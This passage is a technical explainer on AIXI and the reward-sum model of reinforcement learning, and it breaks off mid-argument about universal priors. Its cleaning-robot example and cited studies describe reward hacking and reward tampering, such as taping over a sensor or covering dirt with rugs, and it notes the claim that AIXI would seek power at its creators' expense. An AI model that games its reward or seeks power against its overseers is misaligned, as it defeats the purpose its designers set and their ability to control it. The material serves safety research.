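# AIXI and the reward-sum model of reinforcement learning: assumptions, limits and consequences for AI safety

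## Agents, histories, states and rewards

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by means of rewards, numbers that score how it is doing. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists still use AIXI as a limiting case of very capable AI. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as an agent that solves general reinforcement learning problems by planning with this weighted mixture of environments.

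Many arguments about the safety of advanced AI concern AIXI or agents like it. A single example can illustrate the few terms needed to assess these arguments. A robot has to keep the floor of one room clean. It works for eight hours, until its owner comes home at six. Once an hour a dirt sensor reads "clean" or "dirty", and the robot receives a reward of 1 for a clean reading and 0 for a dirty one. The floor is dirty at the start, vacuuming it takes two hours, and once clean it stays clean. The robot can also put tape over the sensor, which then reads "clean" even if the floor is dirty. The example adapts one from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an office robot that earns reward for seeing no messes closes its eyes.

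### The loop of action and percept

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a percept eₜ. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a percept as an observation oₜ and possibly a reward rₜ. In AIXI, every percept includes a reward. For the robot, a step is an hour. Its actions include running the vacuum, standing still and taping the sensor. Its observation is the sensor's reading, and its reward is the 0 or 1 that comes with the reading. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ.

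*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines the two rules that govern the loop between agent and environment. A policy maps every history to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. An environment maps every history and next action to probabilities for the next percept. Together they give every possible history a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions and percepts, each given what came before. The formalism represents only actions, percepts and these probabilities, not physical objects such as a room or a floor.

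The agent usually does not know which environment it is in, so Wyeth and Hutter represent its beliefs with the same kind of mathematical object as the true environment. These beliefs are typically a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of candidate environments whose weights change as the agent receives percepts.

The return is the sum of rewards over time. If the interaction never ends, the sum can be infinite, so theorists usually multiply each reward by a discount that shrinks with delay. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 the return is

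G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) illustrates discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. He also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The discount is part of the objective, so changing it can change which behaviour is best. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Vacuuming is then no better than standing still, since both earn the robot 0 in the first hour, while taping the sensor earns 1 at once.

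Daswani and Leike point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change the problem, at least where the agent cannot influence how long the interaction lasts. For example, over a fixed eight-hour day, giving the robot rewards of 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0 would favour the same policies.

The value of a policy is its expected return,

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

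where the expectation runs over the histories that the policy and the environment make possible. The value function gives this number from any point in the interaction onwards, counting only the rewards still to come.

Without discounting, a robot that vacuums first and then rests earns 0 in the first hour of its day and 1 in each of the other seven, so this policy has a value of 7. A robot that tapes its sensor and stands still earns 8 if the tape holds all day and 1 if it falls off after the first reading. If the tape holds with probability p, the value of taping is 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p, which is higher than 7 only if p is greater than 6/7.

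The expectation depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. A robot that puts p at 0.95 will tape the sensor, because by its own beliefs taping is worth 7.65. If p is actually 0.5, taping will earn 4.5 on average, which is less than vacuuming would have earned. An agent is Bayes-optimal when its policy has the highest value under its own beliefs, but such a policy can do badly in the true environment.

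### States and the Markov assumption

Most work on reinforcement learning starts from a more structured model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. In the robot's world, a state would include whether the floor is clean, how far the vacuuming has got, and whether there is tape on the sensor. The agent in an MDP observes the state directly, so its policy only needs to map states to actions.

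The assumption buys a great deal. The best achievable value of a state satisfies a simple recursion, the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }.

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Many learning algorithms adjust their value estimates until they satisfy this equation. The agent can use what it learns about a state each time it returns to that state.

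Murphy treats the MDP as a special case of a more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a state but the agent sees only an incomplete or noisy observation of it. The robot as described is in that position, because its reading leaves out the tape.

AIXI's setting is more general still, because the theory supplies no state and the next percept may depend on the entire history. Suppose the robot's latest reading is "clean" and the owner is about to wipe the sensor and remove anything stuck to it. If the robot has vacuumed for two hours, the next reading will also be "clean". If the sensor was taped over and the robot did no vacuuming, the next reading will be "dirty". The latest percept is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict the next one.

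Murphy notes that one can always restore the Markov property formally by enlarging the state to include the entire past. But such a state never occurs twice, so an agent cannot learn about it by returning to it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that agents meant to succeed across a vast range of environments cannot rely on the Markov property, and that guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove without it.

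### Four things that go by the name of reward

In an MDP whose state the agent can see, it makes little difference whether we treat reward as a fact about the world or as a signal the agent receives. In a real room the two can differ, and so can two other quantities that are often called reward.

A state-based reward depends on the condition of the world. For example, it could be 1 for every hour in which the floor is actually clean. The reward received is the number that arrives at the robot's input, which the designer has tied to the sensor's reading. The return is the sum of the rewards received. A utility function can express the owner's preferences over the whole day by assigning one number to each complete history or outcome. If the owner wants a clean floor at six and, for the neighbours' sake, no more than three hours of vacuuming in total, a day that meets both conditions has utility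 1 and any other day has utility 0, so the utility cannot be determined from any single hour.

| The robot's day | Sum of state-based rewards | Return (undiscounted) | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums for the first two hours, then rests | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Rests for five hours, then vacuums for two | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vacuums for all eight hours | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tapes the sensor and stands still | 0 | 8 | 0 |

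The return differs from the owner's utility even when the sensor works perfectly. Vacuuming all day gives the same return as vacuuming for two hours, though the owner minds the noise. Starting late lowers the return by five points, which makes no difference to the owner. The return differs from the sum of state-based rewards only when the tape is used, and that day has the highest return in the table, even though no cleaning happens.

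With the tape in place, the reading no longer matches the floor, but the number the robot receives still matches the reading. If the robot fed a 1 straight into its own input, the number received would no longer match the reading either. Either act would count as reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces or delivers the reward instead of doing the task.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extends the MDP to distinguish true reward from observed reward. Its model has a true reward function on states and a corruption function that maps the true reward of each state to the reward the agent observes. In uncorrupted states, the two rewards are equal. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and in that state the corruption function maps every true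 reward to the maximum. A corruption function can model tape on the sensor in the same way.

They also proved that an agent cannot tell from observed rewards alone which states are corrupt. If we replace any true reward function with values between 0 and 1 by 1 minus itself, and adjust the corruption function to match, the agent receives the same rewards as before, even though the good states are now bad. A robot that has both vacuumed and taped therefore cannot work out from its rewards which of the two the owner wanted. It needs other information, such as an assurance that certain states are not corrupt.

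*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small experiment similar to the example. A simulated robot was placed on a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and the one that always used the bin scored 23.9, although the first disposed of nothing and the second disposed of 3.6 patches on average.

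Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's signal, with an extra term that guided it towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 training episodes it reached a sensor score of 23, used two rugs and delivered nothing. This robot did not tamper with the sensor, but its behaviour is still reward hacking because it got high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. The result is weak evidence about learning systems in general, because Osei designed the loophole on purpose and trained on a single layout. The published figures for the run are also slightly inconsistent, since a score of 23 implies that three patches stopped looking dirty and the paper reports two.

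A better reward function, defined on what the robot does and sees, could in principle repair the signal. Amodei and colleagues observe that one equivalent to the true objective always exists, but that it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it in practice. Even in the toy case, a rule that rewards "clean" only if no tape has been applied since the last inspection depends on the history, and it covers only one of many tricks.

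### Preferences and expected utility

The owner's 1 and 0 have a foundation in expected utility theory. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance of a clean floor at six and a 10% chance of a dirty one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's ranking of lotteries meets four axioms, it matches a ranking by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The first axiom, completeness, requires that the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in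 the same proportions, does not change their order.

Murphy describes maximising expected summed reward as an instance of maximising expected utility. This is correct, because the return assigns one number to each history and is therefore a utility function. However, the four axioms of expected utility theory do not guarantee that every utility function can be written as a sum of rewards. If the outcomes are whole days, for example, the axioms yield a number for each day, but that number may not divide into hourly rewards that each depend only on what happened in that hour. The claim that rewards can express every goal, known as the reward hypothesis, therefore needs a separate argument. The axioms also do not require an agent to represent a utility function internally or to receive one through a sensor.

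AIXI is a more specific model. Wyeth and Hutter note that its standard definition covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal, not arbitrary decision-theoretic agents. They think this drive would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give it. They also point out that frontier AI systems are now trained mainly to predict text, with reinforcement learning as an important addition. A conclusion about AIXI may therefore depend on its intelligence, on its having goals at all, or on the particular form of its goal, and other systems may share only some of these. It therefore matters what we assume when we model an intelligent agent as maximising an expected sum of rewards, and which conclusions about safety depend on that assumption.

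## How AIXI chooses an action

An agent that knows the probability of each response its environment could make to each action can find the best policy by calculation alone. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls this agent AIμ, where μ is the true environment, and notes that it only restates ordinary decision theory. AIXI doesn't know μ, so it does the same calculation with its weighted mixture of computable environments instead. Hutter writes this mixture as the Greek letter ξ (xi), which gives AIXI its name.

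The calculation combines a prior over environments, a rule for revising the prior as percepts arrive, and a planning method. It is easiest to follow in an example with only two possible environments.

### The prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict the next bit of a sequence without knowing anything about what produces it. His universal prior is defined using a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program, whose input is random bits from coin flips. The flips produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior gives each sequence the probability that the machine's output begins with it, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all the programs whose output begins with that sequence.

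Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. A string of a million ones has a comparatively high probability because a short program can produce it, while a typical random string of the same length has almost none because no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. The prior thus quantifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It still gives some weight to every explanation that fits the data, but longer explanations get less.

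Solomonoff's programs print output but take no input. Hutter's 2000 paper introducing AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extends them from prediction to action by letting them also read the agent's actions. Each program now describes an environment. It reads an action, prints a percept, reads the next action, and so on, so an action can never affect an earlier percept.

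Suppose that only two such programs exist and that the agent has two actions. In environment A, whose program is 4 bits long, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and action 2 gives 0. In environment B, whose program is 6 bits long, action 1 also gives 0.5, but action 2 gives 1. The weights are 1/16 for A and 1/64 for B, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1.

### Updating on the history

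After each percept, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to multiply each environment's weight by the probability of that percept in that environment, and then rescales the weights. For a deterministic program, this probability is either 1 or 0, so updating removes the programs that would have printed something else and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

In the example, the agent learns nothing from action 1, because both environments predict a reward of 0.5. The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however often the agent takes it. Taking action 2 once is enough to identify the environment, because a reward of 0 rules out B and a reward of 1 rules out A.

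When all programs are considered, infinitely many always fit the history, so the agent never reaches certainty in this way, but its predictions still improve. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) give a version of Hutter's theorem on the gap between the probabilities that ξ assigns to the next percept and the true ones. The expected squares of these gaps, summed over all time, total at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693. An infinite sum of squared gaps can stay below a finite limit only if the gaps shrink towards zero. The theorem covers only predictions along the course of action the agent actually takes, not predictions of what would have followed from other actions.

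### Planning

With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. With two steps left, the agent evaluates each action by considering every percept that might follow, working out the best it could do after each one, and averaging over the percepts. Longer plans repeat the pattern, with a maximum wherever the agent chooses and an average wherever the environment responds. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

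Each maximum comes after the average over the previous percept because the agent will see that percept before it has to choose again. This order gives information its value. An agent that had to commit in advance to a fixed list of actions would gain nothing from finding out whether it was in A or B.

Let m be the number of steps the agent has left in the two-environment world. Always taking action 1 yields an expected total reward of 0.5m. If the agent tries action 2 first, its expected reward for that step is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the reward it receives shows which environment it is in. It then goes back to action 1 in A or stays with action 2 in B, so each later step yields 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average. The expected total is 0.2 + 0.6(m − 1).

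| Steps left (m) | Always take action 1 | Try action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

Experimenting lowers expected reward by 0.3 in the first step and raises it by 0.1 in every later step. The two policies tie at m = 4, and from m = 5 the agent experiments, even though it assigns probability 0.8 to the attempt earning nothing.

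Many learning algorithms explore because their designers add random actions or a bonus for novelty. AIXI needs neither, because it plans to explore whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI therefore does not seek out novelty for its own sake and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain of its environment.

How much AIXI explores depends on its prior and on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. If B's program is d bits longer than A's, the break-even horizon is m = 2^d steps. If B's program were 10 bits long instead of 6, the experiment would be worthwhile only with a horizon of more than 64 steps. Each further bit doubles this threshold, and the length of a program depends partly on the choice of universal machine.

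### The formula

Hutter's rule puts all of this into one expression. In the notation used so far, with m now standing for the last step of the agent's life, AIXI's action at step t is

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each max and Σ contain what it ranges over. U is the universal machine, q is a program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The 2000 paper uses different letters in the formula and calls the reward "credit". Hutter's 2005 book made the modern form standard.

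The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The sum on the far right is calculated for one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from the first step of the agent's life to the last. It adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly these percepts in response to these actions. The part of the sequence before step t has already happened, so the sum excludes any program that fails to reproduce the past. The formula therefore needs no separate step for updating.

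The bracket to its left is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of that sequence. Multiplying the two gives the total reward in one possible future, weighted by that future's probability. The sums and maxima are then evaluated backward from step m to the present, which is the planning step. The "arg max" at the front returns the action with the highest value, rather than the value itself.

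The formula doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1. This doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses, because rescaling would multiply the value of every available action by the same number. For m = 5 in the example, the raw values at the first step are 0.195 for always taking action 1 and 0.203 for trying action 2, in the same proportion as the rescaled values, 2.5 and 2.6.

All the programs q are deterministic, which raises the question of how AIXI deals with chance. If an environment flips a coin at each of ten steps, the sum includes 1,024 programs for it, each with a different list of results written into it. Each has ten more bits than the basic program and so 1/1,024 of its weight. Together they behave like one program with a fair coin. An alternative form of the rule uses probabilistic environments directly. It keeps the chain of sums and maxima and replaces the last sum by

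Σ_ρ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here ρ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the probability of the percepts e₁…eₘ in environment ρ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₘ, and K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program that describes ρ. In this form, AIXI is clearly a Bayesian agent with a very large set of hypotheses. The set includes environments that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1.

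Veness and colleagues call the two forms formally equivalent. Hutter's 2000 proof establishes the slightly weaker result that the two mixtures agree up to a factor that stays within fixed bounds. Agents built on them could therefore, in principle, choose differently when two actions are nearly equal in value.

Authors also treat the horizon differently, and this difference matters more in practice. In the formula above, the last step is fixed, so the agent's horizon shrinks as it gets older. Veness and colleagues use a window that moves forward with the agent and always covers the same number of future rewards. In the two-environment world, an agent with a life of 100 steps tries action 2 straight away. An agent that always considers only the next three rewards never tries it, even if it lives for ever, because it learns nothing from action 1 and so faces the same choice at every step.

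### What the definition assumes

AIXI's environment has to be computable, meaning that some program can calculate its responses or their probabilities. There are only countably many programs, so AIXI can give each one a positive weight. The true environment then has positive weight too, a condition theorists call a grain of truth. The class of computable environments is very wide, and includes environments whose rules change over time or that contain other computable agents. Our own world belongs to it if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. *From AGI to ASI* describes this as a widely accepted, though not undisputed, conjecture. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosophical study of the universal prior, considers it hard to evaluate. AIXI itself lies outside the class because it isn't computable.

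Because reward arrives as part of the percept, AIXI starts without any description of its task and learns which actions bring reward in the same way as it learns what it will see. Hutter chose this design because humans will be part of the agent's environment and want to dictate what counts as good. But the programs in the mixture predict only the numbers that arrive. If AIXI ran the cleaning robot, one program might base reward on the state of the floor and another on the sensor's reading, and the two would be rival predictors of the same signal. Hutter also assumes that rewards lie between zero and some fixed maximum and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, which ensures that expected values exist and that there is a best action.

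Someone outside the agent has to set its horizon or discount. Hutter describes AIXI as parameter-free, but he acknowledges in his 2000 paper that its behaviour depends on the horizon in a non-trivial way. A discount has a similar effect. If the agent in the example lives forever and discounts by a factor γ at each step, trying action 2 is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.75.

AIXI has unlimited computation, which takes no time. The environment doesn't change while AIXI goes through every program and every future, so AIXI never has to accept a worse decision to save computation. Hutter argues that unlimited computation still wouldn't make artificial intelligence trivial. It would be enough to play perfect chess, because the rules define the problem completely, but driving a car would also require someone to define the problem precisely. He offers AIXI as such a definition for intelligent action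 in general.

A fixed boundary separates the agent from the world. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes, one that carries actions to the environment and one that carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The environment therefore cannot damage or rewrite AIXI's calculation, and the hypotheses in the mixture describe such an event only through the percepts that would follow it.

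AIXI also has a single lifetime with no resets, so some mistakes will be permanent. Hutter has in mind an agent with a lifetime of about 2^32 cycles of action and percept, while the number of possible combinations of one action and one percept is around 2^65,536. Even a single percept will rarely recur. In the two-environment example, a failed experiment loses only half a point. If trying action 2 in environment A instead ended all future reward, the experiment would have an expected reward of 0.2m, compared with 0.5m for always taking action 1, and would not be justified however long the horizon. A series of separate episodes, such as one chess game after another, is a special case in Hutter's framework.

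### Why no computer can run AIXI

To evaluate the formula, we have to know which programs print a given sequence of percepts. We can confirm that a program prints the sequence by running it until it does. But a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print the sequence later or may never print it, and no general procedure can determine which. This is a form of the halting problem. We can therefore only approximate the total, by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight once it prints the sequence. The total rises towards the correct value, but we never know how much is still missing. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as "only asymptotically computable".

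No computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose we have a computable predictor. We run it, look at the probabilities it gives for the next bit, and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. We repeat this for every later bit. The resulting sequence is computable, since we have just described a program for it, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Any predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences must therefore be incomputable, and AIXI is incomputable because its prior is such a predictor.

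Planning takes a lot of computation even when prediction doesn't. With two actions and two possible percepts, a full search 20 steps ahead has to examine 4^20 futures, about a trillion. Veness and colleagues conclude that we should treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour given unlimited computation, not as an algorithm, much as game theorists use the minimax principle.

### AIXItl

Because AIXI is incomputable, Hutter also proposed a bounded version, AIXItl, in the same 2000 paper. He assumes that some program of at most l bits, using at most t steps of computation per cycle, behaves intelligently enough for our purposes. We don't know which program it is, but there are only finitely many candidates, so AIXItl runs all of them in every cycle and acts on the best proposal.

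The main difficulty for AIXItl is identifying which candidate programs choose good actions. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Because a program could output an enormous estimate for any action, AIXItl considers only programs for which it has found a formal proof that they never overstate their value. It then follows the one with the highest estimate. To search for the proofs, an implementation would need a system of first-order logic with a universal Turing machine defined inside it.

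Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent with the same limits on computation time per cycle (t) and program length (l), using a measure of intelligence that counts only what can be proved about an agent's performance. AIXItl's own computation time per cycle is on the order of t·2^l. A length limit of 100 bits, far too short for any useful program, already allows about 10^30 candidate programs. AIXItl shows that an optimal agent of this kind is possible in principle under finite limits, but it is no more practical than AIXI.

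### The Monte Carlo approximation

For almost a decade, nobody knew whether the theory could lead to an agent that would run on a real computer. Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver, built one in 2009, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced each half of AIXI with a method that needs less computation, using context-tree weighting to learn about the environment and Monte Carlo tree search to plan.

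Context-tree weighting writes the history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the few bits just before it. A prediction suffix tree records how far back to look: one bit may be enough in some contexts, while others need five. For each context the method counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is a one is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

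so that one zero and three ones give 3.5/5, or 0.7. The agent doesn't know which tree is right and averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. As in AIXI, the weight of each tree is 2 to the minus the length of its description. A direct calculation would take time of the order of 2^(2^D), but context-tree weighting gets the same average in time proportional to D. Veness and colleagues extended the method so that the agent's actions form part of the context and the agent predicts only the percepts.

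Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures instead of going through them all. The agent starts from its present history, simulates an action, draws a percept from its own model, and repeats this until it reaches a future it has not yet explored. From there it picks actions by a simple rule, which in most of the experiments is random choice, until it reaches the horizon. It adds up the simulated rewards and uses the total to update the average value of every action along the path. Within the simulations, it favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When its computation time runs out, it takes the action with the best average. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimates converge to the values that a full expectimax search would give.

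The agent also updates its model along each simulated path, as it would if the percepts were real. A simulated experiment can therefore improve later simulated decisions, so the search can favor gaining information even at the expense of some immediate reward, as in the two-environment example. In principle, the agent then explores as AIXI does, provided that the true environment is among its models and the search has enough time.

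Veness and colleagues tested the agent on various problems with chance and incomplete information and called the results encouraging. The best-known problem is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They showed that the theory can guide the design of a working program, but the program differs greatly from AIXI. Its context trees cover only patterns that depend on the last D bits, while AIXI's universal prior covers every computable pattern. If we encode each hour of the cleaning robot's day in four bits, a tree of depth 16 covers about four hours, so the context no longer shows that tape was put on five hours ago.

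### Work since then

Researchers have tried to widen the class of models while keeping the agent practical to run. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) keeps a class that can express any program and replaces the search through all programs with statistical sampling. Its models must keep pace with the environment, which in effect penalizes slow programs. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) stays closer to MC-AIXI-CTW and adapts its context trees to work with logical statements about the history instead of raw bits. This lets a designer supply background knowledge more easily, but also requires the designer to do some of the agent's work.

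Other papers change the theory itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes the boundary between agent and world by letting the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Its hypotheses then describe whole universes that contain the agent, and the agent can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) replaces the classical environments with quantum ones and states that the result is impractical to implement.

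More recent work links AIXI to large neural networks. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, argues that a network trained to predict sequences could in principle approach the universal predictor as its size and the variety of its data grow. On this view, training a language model on internet text is a crude, resource-limited version of the learning half of AIXI, and planning would still have to be added. The paper describes its argument as neither complete nor conclusive. It also concedes that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive and that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern progress. Today's systems do search and plan to some extent, through software built around the models and through reinforcement learning after the initial training, but how close this comes to the planning half of AIXI is still an open question.

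## Why AIXI is used as a model of general intelligence, and where its guarantees stop

Theorists use AIXI as a model of general intelligence mainly because it assumes little about its environment. Standard theories of reinforcement learning assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed, that the current state contains everything relevant, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI assumes only that the environment is computable. *From AGI to ASI* points out that this assumption covers every task that a computable reward function can describe. Researchers can therefore use AIXI to reason about systems far more capable than today's without guessing how engineers will build them.

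Theorists also call AIXI optimal, but "optimal" has several definitions. AIXI meets some of them by definition, every agent meets some others, and there are some that AIXI doesn't meet.

### A score for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence. They took intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each policy π the score

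Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V_μ(π) is the value of policy π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. A policy scores well if it earns reward in many environments, and simple environments count the most.

The two-environment example, where A and B have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives a small version of the score. Suppose the agent lives for ten steps, and a policy's value in each environment is its total reward divided by ten. A policy that always takes action 1 has a value of 0.5 in both environments, so it scores 0.5. A policy that tries action 2 first and then repeats whichever action gives more reward has a value of 0.45 in A and 1 in B, so it scores 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56. AIXI calculates the same weighted sums when it plans, but without dividing by ten.

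Legg and Hutter score a policy's intelligence by its expected return under AIXI's prior. AIXI maximises this return, so it gets the top score by construction. That score is evidence that AIXI is intelligent only if we have independent reasons to accept the measure. Legg and Hutter's reason was that many informal definitions of intelligence are special cases of theirs. *From AGI to ASI*, which they both co-wrote, concedes that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to work in ours. But restricting the set of worlds would bring back the strong assumptions that the framework was meant to avoid.

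The measure also does not depend on how an agent chooses its actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising what AIXI would do in the first k steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 459 make up less than 1% of the possible return. A lookup table with AIXI's action for every history up to that point would therefore come within 0.01 of the maximum. Nobody could compile such a table, but it would score as highly intelligent without doing any reasoning.

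### AIXI as an upper bound

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI to reason about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. Researchers can study such systems by extrapolating from current ones, which may mislead if superintelligence turns out to be very different, or by starting from the theoretical limit and working down. AIXI provides that limit because no agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below as they get more computation, and *From AGI to ASI* takes this as a sign that intelligence is a continuous quantity that can in principle keep growing. It adds that the brute-force versions of these algorithms need rapidly growing resources for each further step.

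This upper bound is very loose. The same document lists constraints on real superintelligence that AIXI's definition leaves out. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information requires energy. An experiment on an economy or a living organism has to wait for it to respond, unless someone can simulate the response accurately. Many computational problems are too hard to solve exactly. A proof that AIXI could do something is therefore weak evidence that any physical system could.

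*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges several shortcomings of the theory, including that AIXI is incomputable and is missing from its own set of hypotheses. It also accepts that the choice of universal machine, which determines how long each program is, may matter in practice. Many theorists regard this choice as irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length.

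The argument from interpreters works for prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors that Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can always correct a bad starting point. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad starting point can stop the agent from taking the actions needed to correct it.

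### An experiment that AIXI never makes

Suppose we add a third environment, C, to the example. In C, action 1 gives a reward of 0.5, as it does in A and B. But once the agent takes action 2, the reward for that step and every later step is 0.

Suppose C has weight w, A and B share the rest in the same proportions as before, and the agent has m = 10 steps left. Always taking action 1 earns 5 in total. Trying action 2 first earns 5.6 on average if the environment is A or B, and nothing if it is C, so its expected total is 5.6(1 − w). This is less than 5 if w is greater than 0.6/5.6, or about 0.107.

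| Length of C's program | Weight of C | Expected total from trying action 2 first | What AIXI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such program | 0 | 5.6 | Tries action 2 |
| 7 bits | 0.091 | 5.1 | Tries action 2 |
| 6 bits | 0.167 | 4.7 | Always takes action 1 |
| 5 bits | 0.286 | 4.0 | Always takes action 1 |

A one-bit change in the length of one program can change AIXI's behaviour for the rest of its life. Action 1 reveals nothing about the environment, so the agent never gets evidence that would change its choice. A longer life doesn't help much, because the threshold for w rises with m but stays below 1/6. If C's program is 6 bits long, its weight is exactly 1/6, and AIXI would never try action 2, even with a billion steps ahead of it.

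If the true environment is B, AIXI earns 5 when it could have earned 10. It has made no error in calculation, and its predictions are correct, because it expects 0.5 at every step and receives 0.5. Leike and Hutter note that, in general, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong forever. If the true environment is C, the same caution saves AIXI from ruin, but it can't find out which environment it is in without taking the risk.

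### How a universal machine can dictate behaviour

Leike and Hutter proved that for almost any behaviour, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to it.

For any computable policy π, such as standing still, there is an environment ν that gives the same percepts as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. The new mixture ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number, is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

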